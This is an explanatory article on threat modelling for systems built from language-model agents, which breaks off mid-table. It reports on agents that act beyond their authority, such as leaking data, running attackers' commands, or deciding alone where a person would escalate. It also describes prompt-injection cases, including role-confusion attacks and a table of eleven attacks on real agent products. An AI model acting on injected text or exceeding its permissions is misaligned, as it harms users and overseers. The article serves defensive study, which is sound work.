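# Threat modelling for systems built from probabilistic components and many interacting agents

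## What threat modelling is and what it assumes

Threat modelling is the part of security engineering in which people ask what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and what to do about it, preferably before the system is built. The result is a threat model, a structured account of what the system must protect, who or what could harm it, by what routes, and what its builders do about each. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, in which fifteen practitioners set out the field's common ground in 2020, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system for security and privacy concerns. The analyst therefore works from a drawing or description of the system, and anything missing from it goes unexamined.

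Threat modelling methods were developed around conventional software, in which a component given the same input does the same thing. Companies now also build systems from language-model agents, which are programs that read ordinary text, choose a next step and carry it out. An agent given the same input twice may choose different steps. How well the older methods apply to these systems depends on the methods' assumptions, many of which usually go unstated.

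### Four questions

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each. An ordinary accounts office that receives, checks and pays suppliers' invoices can illustrate the questions.

The opening question is "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" pushes a team into re-examining everything it has already built. Analysts usually answer with a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, the flows between them and the outside parties. They also list the assets, which are the things worth protecting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* counts money and accounting data as assets, as well as less tangible things such as customers' trust. Finally, analysts draw trust boundaries, which mark where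 someone must check data or requests before relying on them. In the accounts office, one such boundary runs between the incoming post and the ledger, since a clerk checks a bill before entering it.

The question "What can go wrong?" covers both accidents and adversaries, here perhaps a fraudster with a forged bill or an employee with access to the ledger. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, members of Microsoft's security staff, point out in their 2006 article *Threat Modeling* that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of showing up by accident can still matter, because an attacker will set up the exact conditions that trigger it. It is also hard to know when the question has been fully answered. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that set out many of the field's design principles, called security a negative requirement, because to prove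 that a system prevents all unauthorised use, its builders would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

Analysts therefore use memory aids, the best known of which is STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced it in a paper published inside Microsoft on 1 April 1999, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable to the people who need it) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that nobody granted). Hernan and colleagues pair each threat with the property it violates, so spoofing violates authentication and tampering violates integrity. They also specify which threats to look for in each part of a system: all six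 in processes; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service in data stores and data flows; and spoofing and repudiation in outside parties.

This produces a long list, but a finite one. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, examined a smaller company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, which comes to 166 combinations of element and threat under the 2006 scheme. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe STRIDE as the field's de facto baseline, though they also cite an earlier evaluation that found it time-consuming and prone to miss threats. (Newer variants, among them *ASTRIDE* (2025) and *STRIDE-AI* (2026), adapt the categories to AI.)

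An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. To open a safe, a thief can pick the lock, cut the door, learn the combination or arrange a faulty installation beforehand. These alternatives sit under an OR node. Steps that the attacker must complete together sit under an AND node. For example, to overhear the combination, the thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. The analyst then gives each leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and works upwards. For costs, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children, so the root shows the cost of the cheapest attack. Schneier adds that the tree is of little use without a picture of the attacker, since organised criminals might pay bribes that bored students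 probably wouldn't.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four standard answers. A team can mitigate a threat (a second clerk checks large bills), eliminate it by removing its cause (the office stops accepting new bank details by email), transfer it (the company buys fraud insurance) or accept it (the office ignores discrepancies of a few cents).

The team reviews its work by asking "Did we do a good job?" Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* recommends checking that the diagram matches what the team built, that the team found the threats and dealt properly with each, and that a good test exists to detect the problem. The Manifesto softens the wording to a "good enough" job. Shostack, who helped write it, thinks the softer version can help organisations that are just starting, but that it takes some attention away from the long term.

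### The parts that have to work

The trusted computing base, or TCB, consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers from the 1980s, defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware and software, that enforce a security policy, which is an organisation's set of rules for handling sensitive information. In the accounts office, the TCB includes the program that verifies a manager's approval but not the one that draws the monthly charts. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means that the system's security depends on a part, whether or not that part deserves trust.

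A reference monitor examines each request for access and grants or refuses it. An example is a gateway between the office and its bank that blocks any unapproved transfer. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a requirement from the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that no request can bypass it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

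Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles govern how access controls operate. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, so a gateway verifies the approval for the fiftieth transfer of the day as it did for the first. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the powers the job requires, so a clerk who opens the post cannot sign cheques. It limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the list of programs that an investigator has to audit afterwards.

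### Language models, agents and systems of agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in any passage. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Sampling means picking one token at random according to those probabilities. The program then adds that token to the passage and repeats the calculation.

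A probabilistic component is one whose response to a given input can be described only with probabilities. A language model that samples its output is an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the words "This invoice is" a model gives "valid" a probability of 0.9 and "suspicious" a probability of 0.1. Over many runs with identical input, about one in ten will continue with "suspicious". Developers train models further so that the likely continuations are also useful answers, and they can turn the randomness down. Still, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same prompt (the text a model receives) can yield different outputs because of sampling.

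An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools repeatedly, with some independence from its user. A tool is usually an ordinary program, such as an email search or a payment form. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues until it has finished the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of what recent emails say about an event. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages, writes the summary and saves it to a file. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

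*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "multi-agent system" for any network in which at least two autonomous AI agents interact, whether they exchange messages directly or alter surroundings that they share. Each agent can make its own decisions and may know things that the others don't. Typically the agents also have varying degrees of autonomy, can pursue their own objectives or ones a principal has delegated to them, and can adapt to changes in their surroundings or to what other agents do. The definition covers both a team built for one job and rivals trading in a market. The paper distinguishes these systems from older distributed software by the agents' flexible reasoning and the free-form text in which they often communicate.

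### An accounts office with three agents

Suppose the accounts office, which is invented along with all its figures, now runs on three agents. The reading agent opens suppliers' emails and turns each invoice into a record with the supplier's name, order number, amount and bank account. The checking agent compares the record with the company's purchase orders and supplier register, then approves or rejects it. The paying agent takes the approved records and instructs the bank. All three have the same principal, the company, and pass work through a shared queue.

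An analyst can place the trust boundaries by asking three questions from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that surrounds an agent: what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component is between the data and the operation.

The outermost boundary is between the suppliers and the reading agent. Anyone can send an email across it, which leads to a new record in the queue. A mail filter and a check on the sender's address protect this boundary. Another boundary separates the reading agent from the checking agent. The record that crosses it is tidy, but a stranger may have supplied every value in it, and an approval follows. The safeguard here is to compare the record with the orders and the register.

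The company protects its money with a payment gateway at the boundary between the checking agent and the paying agent. The gateway is a small conventional program that blocks any transfer without an approval and any transfer above €10,000 without a manager's signature. The next boundary is between the paying agent and the bank, which verifies the company's credentials before moving any money.

A short conventional threat model treats the three agents as processes like any others and goes through the STRIDE categories.

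| Threat | In the accounts office | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fraudster writes in a supplier's name | The mail server verifies the sender; the reading agent accepts registered addresses only |
| Tampering | Someone changes a supplier's bank details in the register | Two employees must confirm every change |
| Repudiation | A manager denies having signed for a payment | A log records each signature and its time |
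| Information disclosure | A competitor obtains the prices in the purchase orders | Only the checking agent can read the orders |
| Denial of service | A flood of emails delays the month-end payments | The mail server limits volume; staff can pay by hand |
| Elevation of privilege | The reading agent gains the power to pay | Only the paying agent holds bank credentials, and the gateway checks every transfer |

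The table still omits the threat that someone could submit a valid message twice. Hernan and colleagues noticed this threat in a similar case, a system that collects accounting files from a sales force, only because a prepared checklist reminded them of it. In the accounts office, it would mean paying a genuine invoice twice. A simple remedy is for the gateway to refuse any invoice that the company has already paid.

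An attack tree helps the company decide which defences to buy. The attacker's goal is a payment that the company does not owe, and there are three ways to get it. Forging an invoice requires both the details of an open order (€2,000) and a convincing email (€500), so the AND node costs the sum, €2,500. Bribing an employee to change a supplier's bank details costs €20,000, and stealing the company's bank credentials costs €50,000. The attacker needs only one of the three, so the cost at the root is the lowest, €2,500.

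Suppose the gateway also starts refusing accounts that are not in the register. The forger now has to pay the bribe as well, which brings the total to €22,500, so bribery alone becomes the cheapest route at €20,000. Once two employees must confirm each change, the attacker has to bribe both, and the cost at the root rises to €40,000. A rational attacker would not spend that to obtain a single payment of €10,000. The team then sends 200 forged invoices through the finished system, sees it reject every one, and marks the threat as handled.

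### Six assumptions

Nothing in this threat model is unusual. It rests on six assumptions.

1. Components behave repeatably. The checking agent gives the same invoice the same verdict each time, so the analyst can describe it by what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the traditional TCB in these terms, as a set of deterministic parts such as hardware and operating-system kernels.

2. Instructions are separate from data. The company tells the agents what to do, and the emails and invoices are material for them to work on. A hostile invoice can contain false figures, which the checks against the orders and the register are there to catch.

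3. The company knows its security policy in advance. Before the first email arrives, a manager can write down which agent may do what, with which accounts and up to what sum. Phone apps work this way: the developer of an app with a fixed set of tasks can set out the permissions it needs when the user installs it.

4. Analysts can list the interactions. Every way in which one part affects another appears as an arrow on the diagram, and every arrow gets its STRIDE questions. Van Landuyt, Pasquale and colleagues, in *Threat modeling at run time*, observe that threat modelling mainly pays off where developers plan the architecture and can anticipate the sources of threats. Hernan and colleagues admitted that they could not prove a system safe from the safety of its parts, but their procedure still goes through the diagram one element at a time.

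5. Failures are independent. If the checking agent misses one forged invoice in 20 and the manager misses one in 10, the analyst multiplies the two and expects both to miss one in 200. The attack tree contains a similar step, since it prices two bribes at exactly twice the cost of one.

6. A passed test stays passed. The 200 rejected forgeries count as evidence about next year's forgeries too, provided nobody alters the design. Van Landuyt and colleagues report that teams in practice model threats once and rarely revise the analysis, because they consider revision too slow and costly. The Manifesto's authors want continuous refinement instead, in rounds that follow changes to the design.

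## Why a language model breaks the rules for trusted components

The payment gateway in the accounts office reliably blocks unapproved transfers, but the checking agent issues the approvals, and no person has to sign for payments below €10,000. For ordinary bills, the company's money is safe only if the language model behind the checking agent works correctly, which puts the model inside the trusted computing base.

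Christodorescu and colleagues describe four difficulties in applying the usual security principles to agents. The model is probabilistic and opaque. The right security policy changes with each task. It is often unclear where in the system to put a guard. Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they come across while working.

### A trusted part that works most of the time

Modern processors have a no-execute (NX) bit, which marks a region of memory as holding only data. If an attacker puts a program there, the processor always blocks it from running, so designers can build other defences that rely on this. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what anyone could build on a probabilistic NX bit, which would block programs only most of the time. An attacker could keep trying until the bit failed, and nobody could prove much about a defence that relied on it.

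When a language model in the trusted computing base (TCB) checks invoices, developers can train it never to approve an unregistered bank account, but training can't guarantee that it will refuse. The probability of refusal depends on the invoice and everything else in the model's input. If the model correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the 1% that it wrongly approves. Engineers can formally verify some security properties of conventional software, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

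Attackers also have good tools for finding the failures. A model turns text into long lists of continuous numbers, which optimisation software can use to search for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Defenders can't easily check the model for weak spots the way an auditor reads source code, because its developers often can't say why it gave a particular answer.

Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. They recommend checking the model against deterministic information from other sources. For example, the SkillFence system uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. The supplier register does a similar job in the accounts office.

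### A policy for every task

The office's managers could list in advance what each agent may do. This works for a system with three narrow jobs, but many agents accept any task the user types.

Suppose a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers store code and track problems, and to say that the team is done. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that, under least privilege, the agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. This policy is sound, but nobody could have written it before the user made the request.

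The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write comments, so its powers should change. The surrounding software could wipe the agent's context (the text it has accumulated) and work out a new policy from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If the software keeps the context, anything strangers have written on the issue page stays in it and could influence the new policy.

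Christodorescu and colleagues hope for policy languages precise enough that software can calculate how each new rule changes an agent's total powers. A person or program would still have to translate a vague request into those rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up position paper, concedes that a perfectly enforced policy may still not capture what the user meant.

### Where to put the guard

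Complete mediation requires a point that every request must pass through and where a guard can determine what the request means. In an operating system, for example, a program that opens a file must request it by name from the kernel, which can check the name against a list of permissions.

Many agents have no comparable layer. Browser agents often work by moving a pointer, clicking and typing. If the paying agent used the bank's website this way, a guard would detect only a click at certain coordinates, which might confirm a payment of €40, confirm one of €40,000 or close a window. The guard could not enforce a rule about payments because it could not tell which clicks made them, and a rule about clicks would be useless. Security researchers call this a semantic gap. Three recent designs, CaMeL, FIDES and ceLLMate, are meant to close it by creating or finding a layer where an agent's actions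 have a recognisable meaning.

Even at a sensible layer, the permitted actions may be impossible to list. A company might want its agent to visit only safe websites, but nobody can list them all. A short list stops the agent from doing its job, and a classifier that judges each address is another probabilistic component.

### Instructions that arrive with the work

Conventional threat models keep instructions separate from data, but agents are useful partly because the data they read can guide what they do. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is a set of instructions from outside. An agent asked to summarise issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another and decide to summarise both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but would probably be glad of it.

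Prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions, exploits the same ability. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish it from a welcome change of plan by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

The problem has been compared to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches more code while it is running. Web pages do this constantly, and browsers cope because they can usually identify which address a script came from and they run it in a sandbox, a confined environment with limited powers. For agents, the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and the nearest thing to a sandbox is often a model's training to prioritise some instructions over others, which works only with some probability.

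An agent that ignored every command in its data could still be manipulated, because any data it acts on influences what it does. For example, a forged invoice that contains no commands, only a plausible line with a new bank account, could lead the agent that reads it to record the wrong account.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Engineers have dealt with confusion between instructions and data before, most famously in SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases, the visitor can type a fragment of a command and the database will execute it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security professionals against relying on the resemblance between the two attacks.

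Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website gives the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the gaps. Whatever the visitor types, the database can't interpret it as a command. This works because a database handles commands and values differently.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. David C imagines a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line reach the model in the same form. Developers can try to detect hostile text, mark the data or train the model to give priority to its proper instructions. In David C's view, each of these measures adds a distinction that the technology does not inherently make.

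In the post, David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with special powers that an outsider manipulates into misusing them for the outsider's benefit. Engineers can usually fix this flaw, but he argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model. They should therefore reduce the chance and impact of an attack, and perhaps not use a model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

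Developers do label the text, using special markers to show which parts came from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why these labels give so little protection. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text inside different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label.

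The researchers then took a conversation about gardening and labelled all of it as the user's words. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning and 2% that it was user text. The model represented the text according to its style, and the label had little effect.

The same confusion showed up in attacks. When Ye and colleagues inserted text that imitated a model's reasoning, the model often complied with requests it would otherwise refuse. When they reworded the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. The rewording experiment is stronger evidence because it tested the effect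 of changing the style, while the 1,000 attempts show a correlation. The named commercial models attacked were from 2025, and newer ones may separate the roles better.

Opinions differ on whether the weakness is permanent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, say that resisting these attacks needs fundamental advances in AI science, and that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent and how much comes from training. Their more cautious view seems right, because the flaw that Ye and colleagues found in how current models represent their input may not be present in every future model.

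### Eleven attacks

Christodorescu and colleagues also classify 11 attacks on real agent products by the security principles each violated. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, they use three other principles. Secure information flow means that sensitive information doesn't reach untrusted places, and they also apply it to cases where untrusted text influences a trusted component. Tamper resistance means that outsiders can't alter the TCB. Under the "human weak link" principle, designers should allow for people who misread a permission prompt, misconfigure a policy or write a bug.

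All 11 attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles.

| Target | Outcome | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Theft of private data, such as emails | Least privilege; complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | Access to all the agent's files | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | Theft of the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance |
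| Amp | Attacker's commands run on a developer's machine | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Takeover of a user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools built on models | Hijacking of the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Theft of personal details | Human weak link |
| Devin (secrets) | Theft of stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Theft of secrets and personal files | Least privilege |
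| Claude Code | Theft of secret access keys | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agents | Attacker's commands run on the machine | Least privilege; human weak link |

In the ChatGPT case, an attacker's text ended up in the Mac app's Memories feature, which stores information the app has gathered about its user. From then on, the app sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker's server. A single hostile document had a lasting effect because it altered something the system presumably trusted. The fix added a check on the web addresses that ChatGPT may contact. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that such checks often rely on classifiers, which makes the TCB probabilistic again.

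In the Claude Code case, a developer's secret keys were sent from the machine to an attacker's server. The product asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it mistakenly exempted one, and the keys were sent through that command.

The exemption was an old-fashioned mistake of a kind that security reviews of ordinary software often find. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) judge that many vulnerabilities in agents belong to classes of weakness long familiar from earlier computing systems. Christodorescu and colleagues partly agree, likening several of the 11 attacks to code injection and one to privilege escalation. Familiar remedies should therefore stop some of these attacks, but there is no established remedy for the entry point, where a model reads a stranger's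 text and acts on it.

The researchers picked the cases as illustrations, so six violations of least privilege in 11 attacks are weak evidence of how common such violations are. The classification also involves judgement. For the Cursor attack, the table shows two principles and the accompanying text lists four.

### Turning the randomness off

Engineers can now make a language model deterministic, but this removes only one of at least three properties that people call "unpredictable". The model's output is no longer random, but it can still change a lot when the input changes slightly, and nobody can specify the model's behaviour in advance.

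Most of the randomness in a model's output comes from sampling. Developers can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. The program then always takes the most probable token. The same input should now give the same output, but with most commercial services it doesn't.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference like this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

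Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Chips often add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

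To measure the effect, the company's researchers asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built the method into SGLang, a widely available program for running models.

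Hardware can also change a model's output, even with sampling off. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with sampling off on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones eliminated that variation on the same test. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition partly to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because a model's ordinary calculations give identical results when the batch is identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds drivers and software libraries as causes. A model can therefore produce identical output, but only while the hardware and software stay the same.

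Determinism lets defenders replay an incident exactly, but it doesn't make an agent less sensitive to small changes of input. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has 1,000 differently worded forgeries of an invoice. With sampling on, the checking agent approves each one with a probability of 1%. With sampling off, it always approves the same ten and rejects the other 990. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases. If anything, the deterministic agent is more convenient for an attacker who has found one of the ten, because that wording works every time. The drop from 61% to 10% that Ye and colleagues measured shows how much can depend on style alone, and Christodorescu and colleagues report that simple changes of wording got past the built-in safeguards in the Cursor attack.

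Even if engineers also made the agent give every rewording of an invoice the same verdict, the company still could not write down the correct verdict for every possible invoice. It uses a language model because nobody has a complete rule for what makes an invoice suspicious. Without such a rule, engineers cannot prove the agent correct, and testers can only check it against examples. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* notes that meaning varies with language, context and culture, and that models perform unevenly across languages, especially those with few resources. The agent can therefore fail in cases nobody thought to test, even without an attacker.

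### Is all security probabilistic?

One reasonable objection is that security has never been certain. An attacker might guess a cryptographic key, memory chips sometimes flip a bit, and employees make mistakes. Engineers deal with such failures by making them rare enough to tolerate. On this view, a model that fails 1% of the time is just a weak component, and engineers should improve it until its failure rate is tolerable too.

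A common type of cryptographic key is a string of 128 random bits, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second for a billion years will try about 3.2 × 10^28 of them, so the chance of success is about one in ten billion. This calculation assumes that the key is truly random, that it stays secret, and that no method of finding it is much faster than guessing. If these assumptions hold, the attacker's cleverness makes no difference. Any of them could be false, but cryptographers state them openly, so other people can test them and know what to replace if one fails.

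A model's 1% failure rate is different because it is an average over the inputs someone chose for a test, and an attacker can choose others. An attacker who works out what the ten successful forgeries have in common can send only invoices of that kind, and the failure rate on those might be close to 100%. Ye and colleagues saw shifts on this scale. Ordinary injected commands made five of six models leak data in 0–2% of attempts, while injected text that imitated the models' reasoning raised the figure to between 56% and 70% for all six, with no change to the models themselves.

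Hardware faults are an intermediate case. Engineers can rely on the rate of random bit flips for planning as long as nobody can cause them deliberately. Once an attacker can, engineers treat the fault as a vulnerability rather than a matter of chance, much as Hernan and colleagues did with the one-in-a-billion flaw.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a provable defence rests on a fixed security assumption. In cryptography the assumption is that a mathematical problem is hard, and in systems security it is that the attacker can't tamper with the trusted computing base (TCB). They say it is unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents. That seems to me the right way to describe the difference, and it answers the objection while accepting that conventional security also involves chance.

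Probabilities are still useful when nobody is choosing inputs to cause harm. If the checking agent wrongly rejects 2% of honest invoices, the company can plan for that as long as next month's invoices resemble last month's. Even so, Microsoft observes that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service, and advises teams to rank threats by impact instead of multiplying impact by likelihood.

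The comparison with fallible staff is the most helpful part of the objection. Companies have never had incorruptible or infallible employees, so they limit what any one person can do, require second signatures and audit the results. All three controls also apply to agents.

Agents may not fail as people do. Schneier and Raghavan describe a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks the worker for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker has an instinct for what is normal, experience of whom to trust, and procedures for passing odd requests to a manager. Most importantly, the worker will stop when something feels wrong. People can still be badly fooled. A caller posing as a police officer once talked restaurant managers into strip-searching their employees, though it took a long phone call. Schneier and Raghavan think that models lack most of these defences and will tend to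 make the decision themselves when a person would ask the boss.

Their evidence is anecdotal, with no measured comparison between models and staff. They regard the overconfidence as a choice that developers make in training, so it may shrink. Even if it does, a fraudster who deceives a model will still learn something about every copy of it, rather than about a single clerk. The fraudster can also rehearse in private on a copy of the same model, with no colleague nearby to become suspicious.

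*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes moving the model out of the TCB. Engineers would treat it as an operating system treats an unknown program, assuming nothing about its behaviour and enforcing the rules from outside. In the accounts office, the checking agent's approval would no longer be enough to release money, and the gateway itself would have to compare each payment with the purchase order. This works for bills that match an order, but a bill without one, such as an emergency plumber's, still needs someone's judgement.

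## Listing threats when interactions are too many to list

The STRIDE table for the accounts office came from asking a fixed set of questions about each part of the system and each flow between parts. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* justifies this method on the grounds that people who list threats by intuition tend to leave some out and count others twice.

The work stays manageable when the number of data flows grows in proportion to the number of agents. Under the 2006 scheme, the analyst answers six questions about each process and three about each data flow, so adding a fourth agent to the end of the company's chain adds nine questions. A chain of 1,000 agents would bring 8,997 questions, which is tedious but possible. If any agent can send a message to any other, the total rises to 3,003,000.

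### Counting the interactions

Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Similarly, there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Possible triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Triples of agents matter because some failures don't show up in any pair. Suppose one agent passes a wrong account number to a second, and both report it to a third, which treats the two reports as independent confirmation. An analyst who looks at the agents two at a time sees only ordinary messages. Checking every triple among 1,000 agents, at one minute each, would take an analyst nearly 1,400 working years.

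These totals ignore the order in which agents act and what they write to each other. Three agents can act in six different orders, which turns 166 million triples into 997 million sequences. The content of messages adds far more possibilities. A form with three yes-or-no boxes can be filled in eight ways, while a 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can be written in 10^60 ways. Most of those messages are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to examine.

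The raw counts overstate the problem. Most pairs of agents in a large system will never interact, and many agents will be copies. If the 1,000 agents come from ten designs, there are only 55 pairings of designs, including each design with itself. This shortcut has a limit because each running copy has its own context and behaves as a distinct agent, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Two copies of the checking agent may treat the same invoice differently because of what each has read that day.

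### Connections missing from the diagram

A data flow diagram labels each arrow with what travels along it. In the accounts office, the arrow from the reading agent to the checking agent carries an invoice record. If the record has a remarks field, the arrow also carries whatever someone writes there, which could be a fact, a guess, a request or an instruction. The tampering category in STRIDE covers changes made to a message on its way, but a message can also do harm through its meaning when nobody has altered it.

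Reid and colleagues write that when agents exchange free-form text, the ways they can fail are "essentially unconstrained". They recommend fixed fields instead, which software can check for gaps and errors. Using fixed fields makes the arrow's label more accurate but removes some of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

Some interactions begin only after the analyst has drawn the diagram. An agent may follow a link that a stranger supplied, start using a new tool, or create another agent and give it part of the job. Two agents can also affect each other without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues mention employees' assistants that encounter each other in shared calendars and documents. Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, because many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries.

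Many companies do not face this problem yet. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and had not yet seen any that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. In a typical system, one agent routed a customer's query to a specialist agent, and only one of them was active at a time. A diagram of such a system can be nearly complete. The main exceptions were coding products, which already create worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

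### From cases to kinds

Threat frameworks for agents list kinds of threat rather than individual interactions, so the list stays the same length whether a company runs three agents or 1,000.

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists the threats to each. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* because STRIDE and five other established methods did not deal adequately with autonomy, machine learning or interaction between agents. The bottom layer is the underlying model. The next four are the data, the toolkit developers use to build agents, the infrastructure that runs them, and the tools for testing and monitoring. The sixth layer, security and compliance, cuts across the others. The top layer is the "agent ecosystem", where agents interact with users and one another. Its list has 13 threats, including false reviews that promote a malicious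 agent.

Huang also wants analysts to consider how the layers interact. In the accounts office, an intruder who breaks into a server (infrastructure) could change the supplier register (data), and the paying agent would then send money to the wrong account (ecosystem). An analyst who examined each layer separately might list all three events without connecting them.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, uses MAESTRO in its guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. It also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a ranked list of risks with examples from real incidents.

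MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, organised by the stages of an attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes its spring 2025 release, which has 14 attacker goals, or "tactics", and added 19 techniques. Several of the new techniques matter for agents, such as impersonation and planting false entries in the documents a model searches. The catalogue's case studies include a hijacked financial transaction in a company's AI assistant, so it is useful for an accounts office. It is less useful for failures that nobody intended, because its entries describe an adversary's actions.

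Microsoft's guidance starts with what is worth protecting, including users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. Teams then decide what the system must never do and map where untrusted data enters. Microsoft treats prompt assembly, where software combines instructions, memory and retrieved documents, as a security boundary, though few conventional diagrams would show it.

### Ten risks in the accounts office

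The OWASP Top 10 is short enough to apply to the accounts office in full. The examples below are invented.

| OWASP risk | In the accounts office | In the earlier STRIDE table? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in an invoice diverts the reading agent from its task | No |
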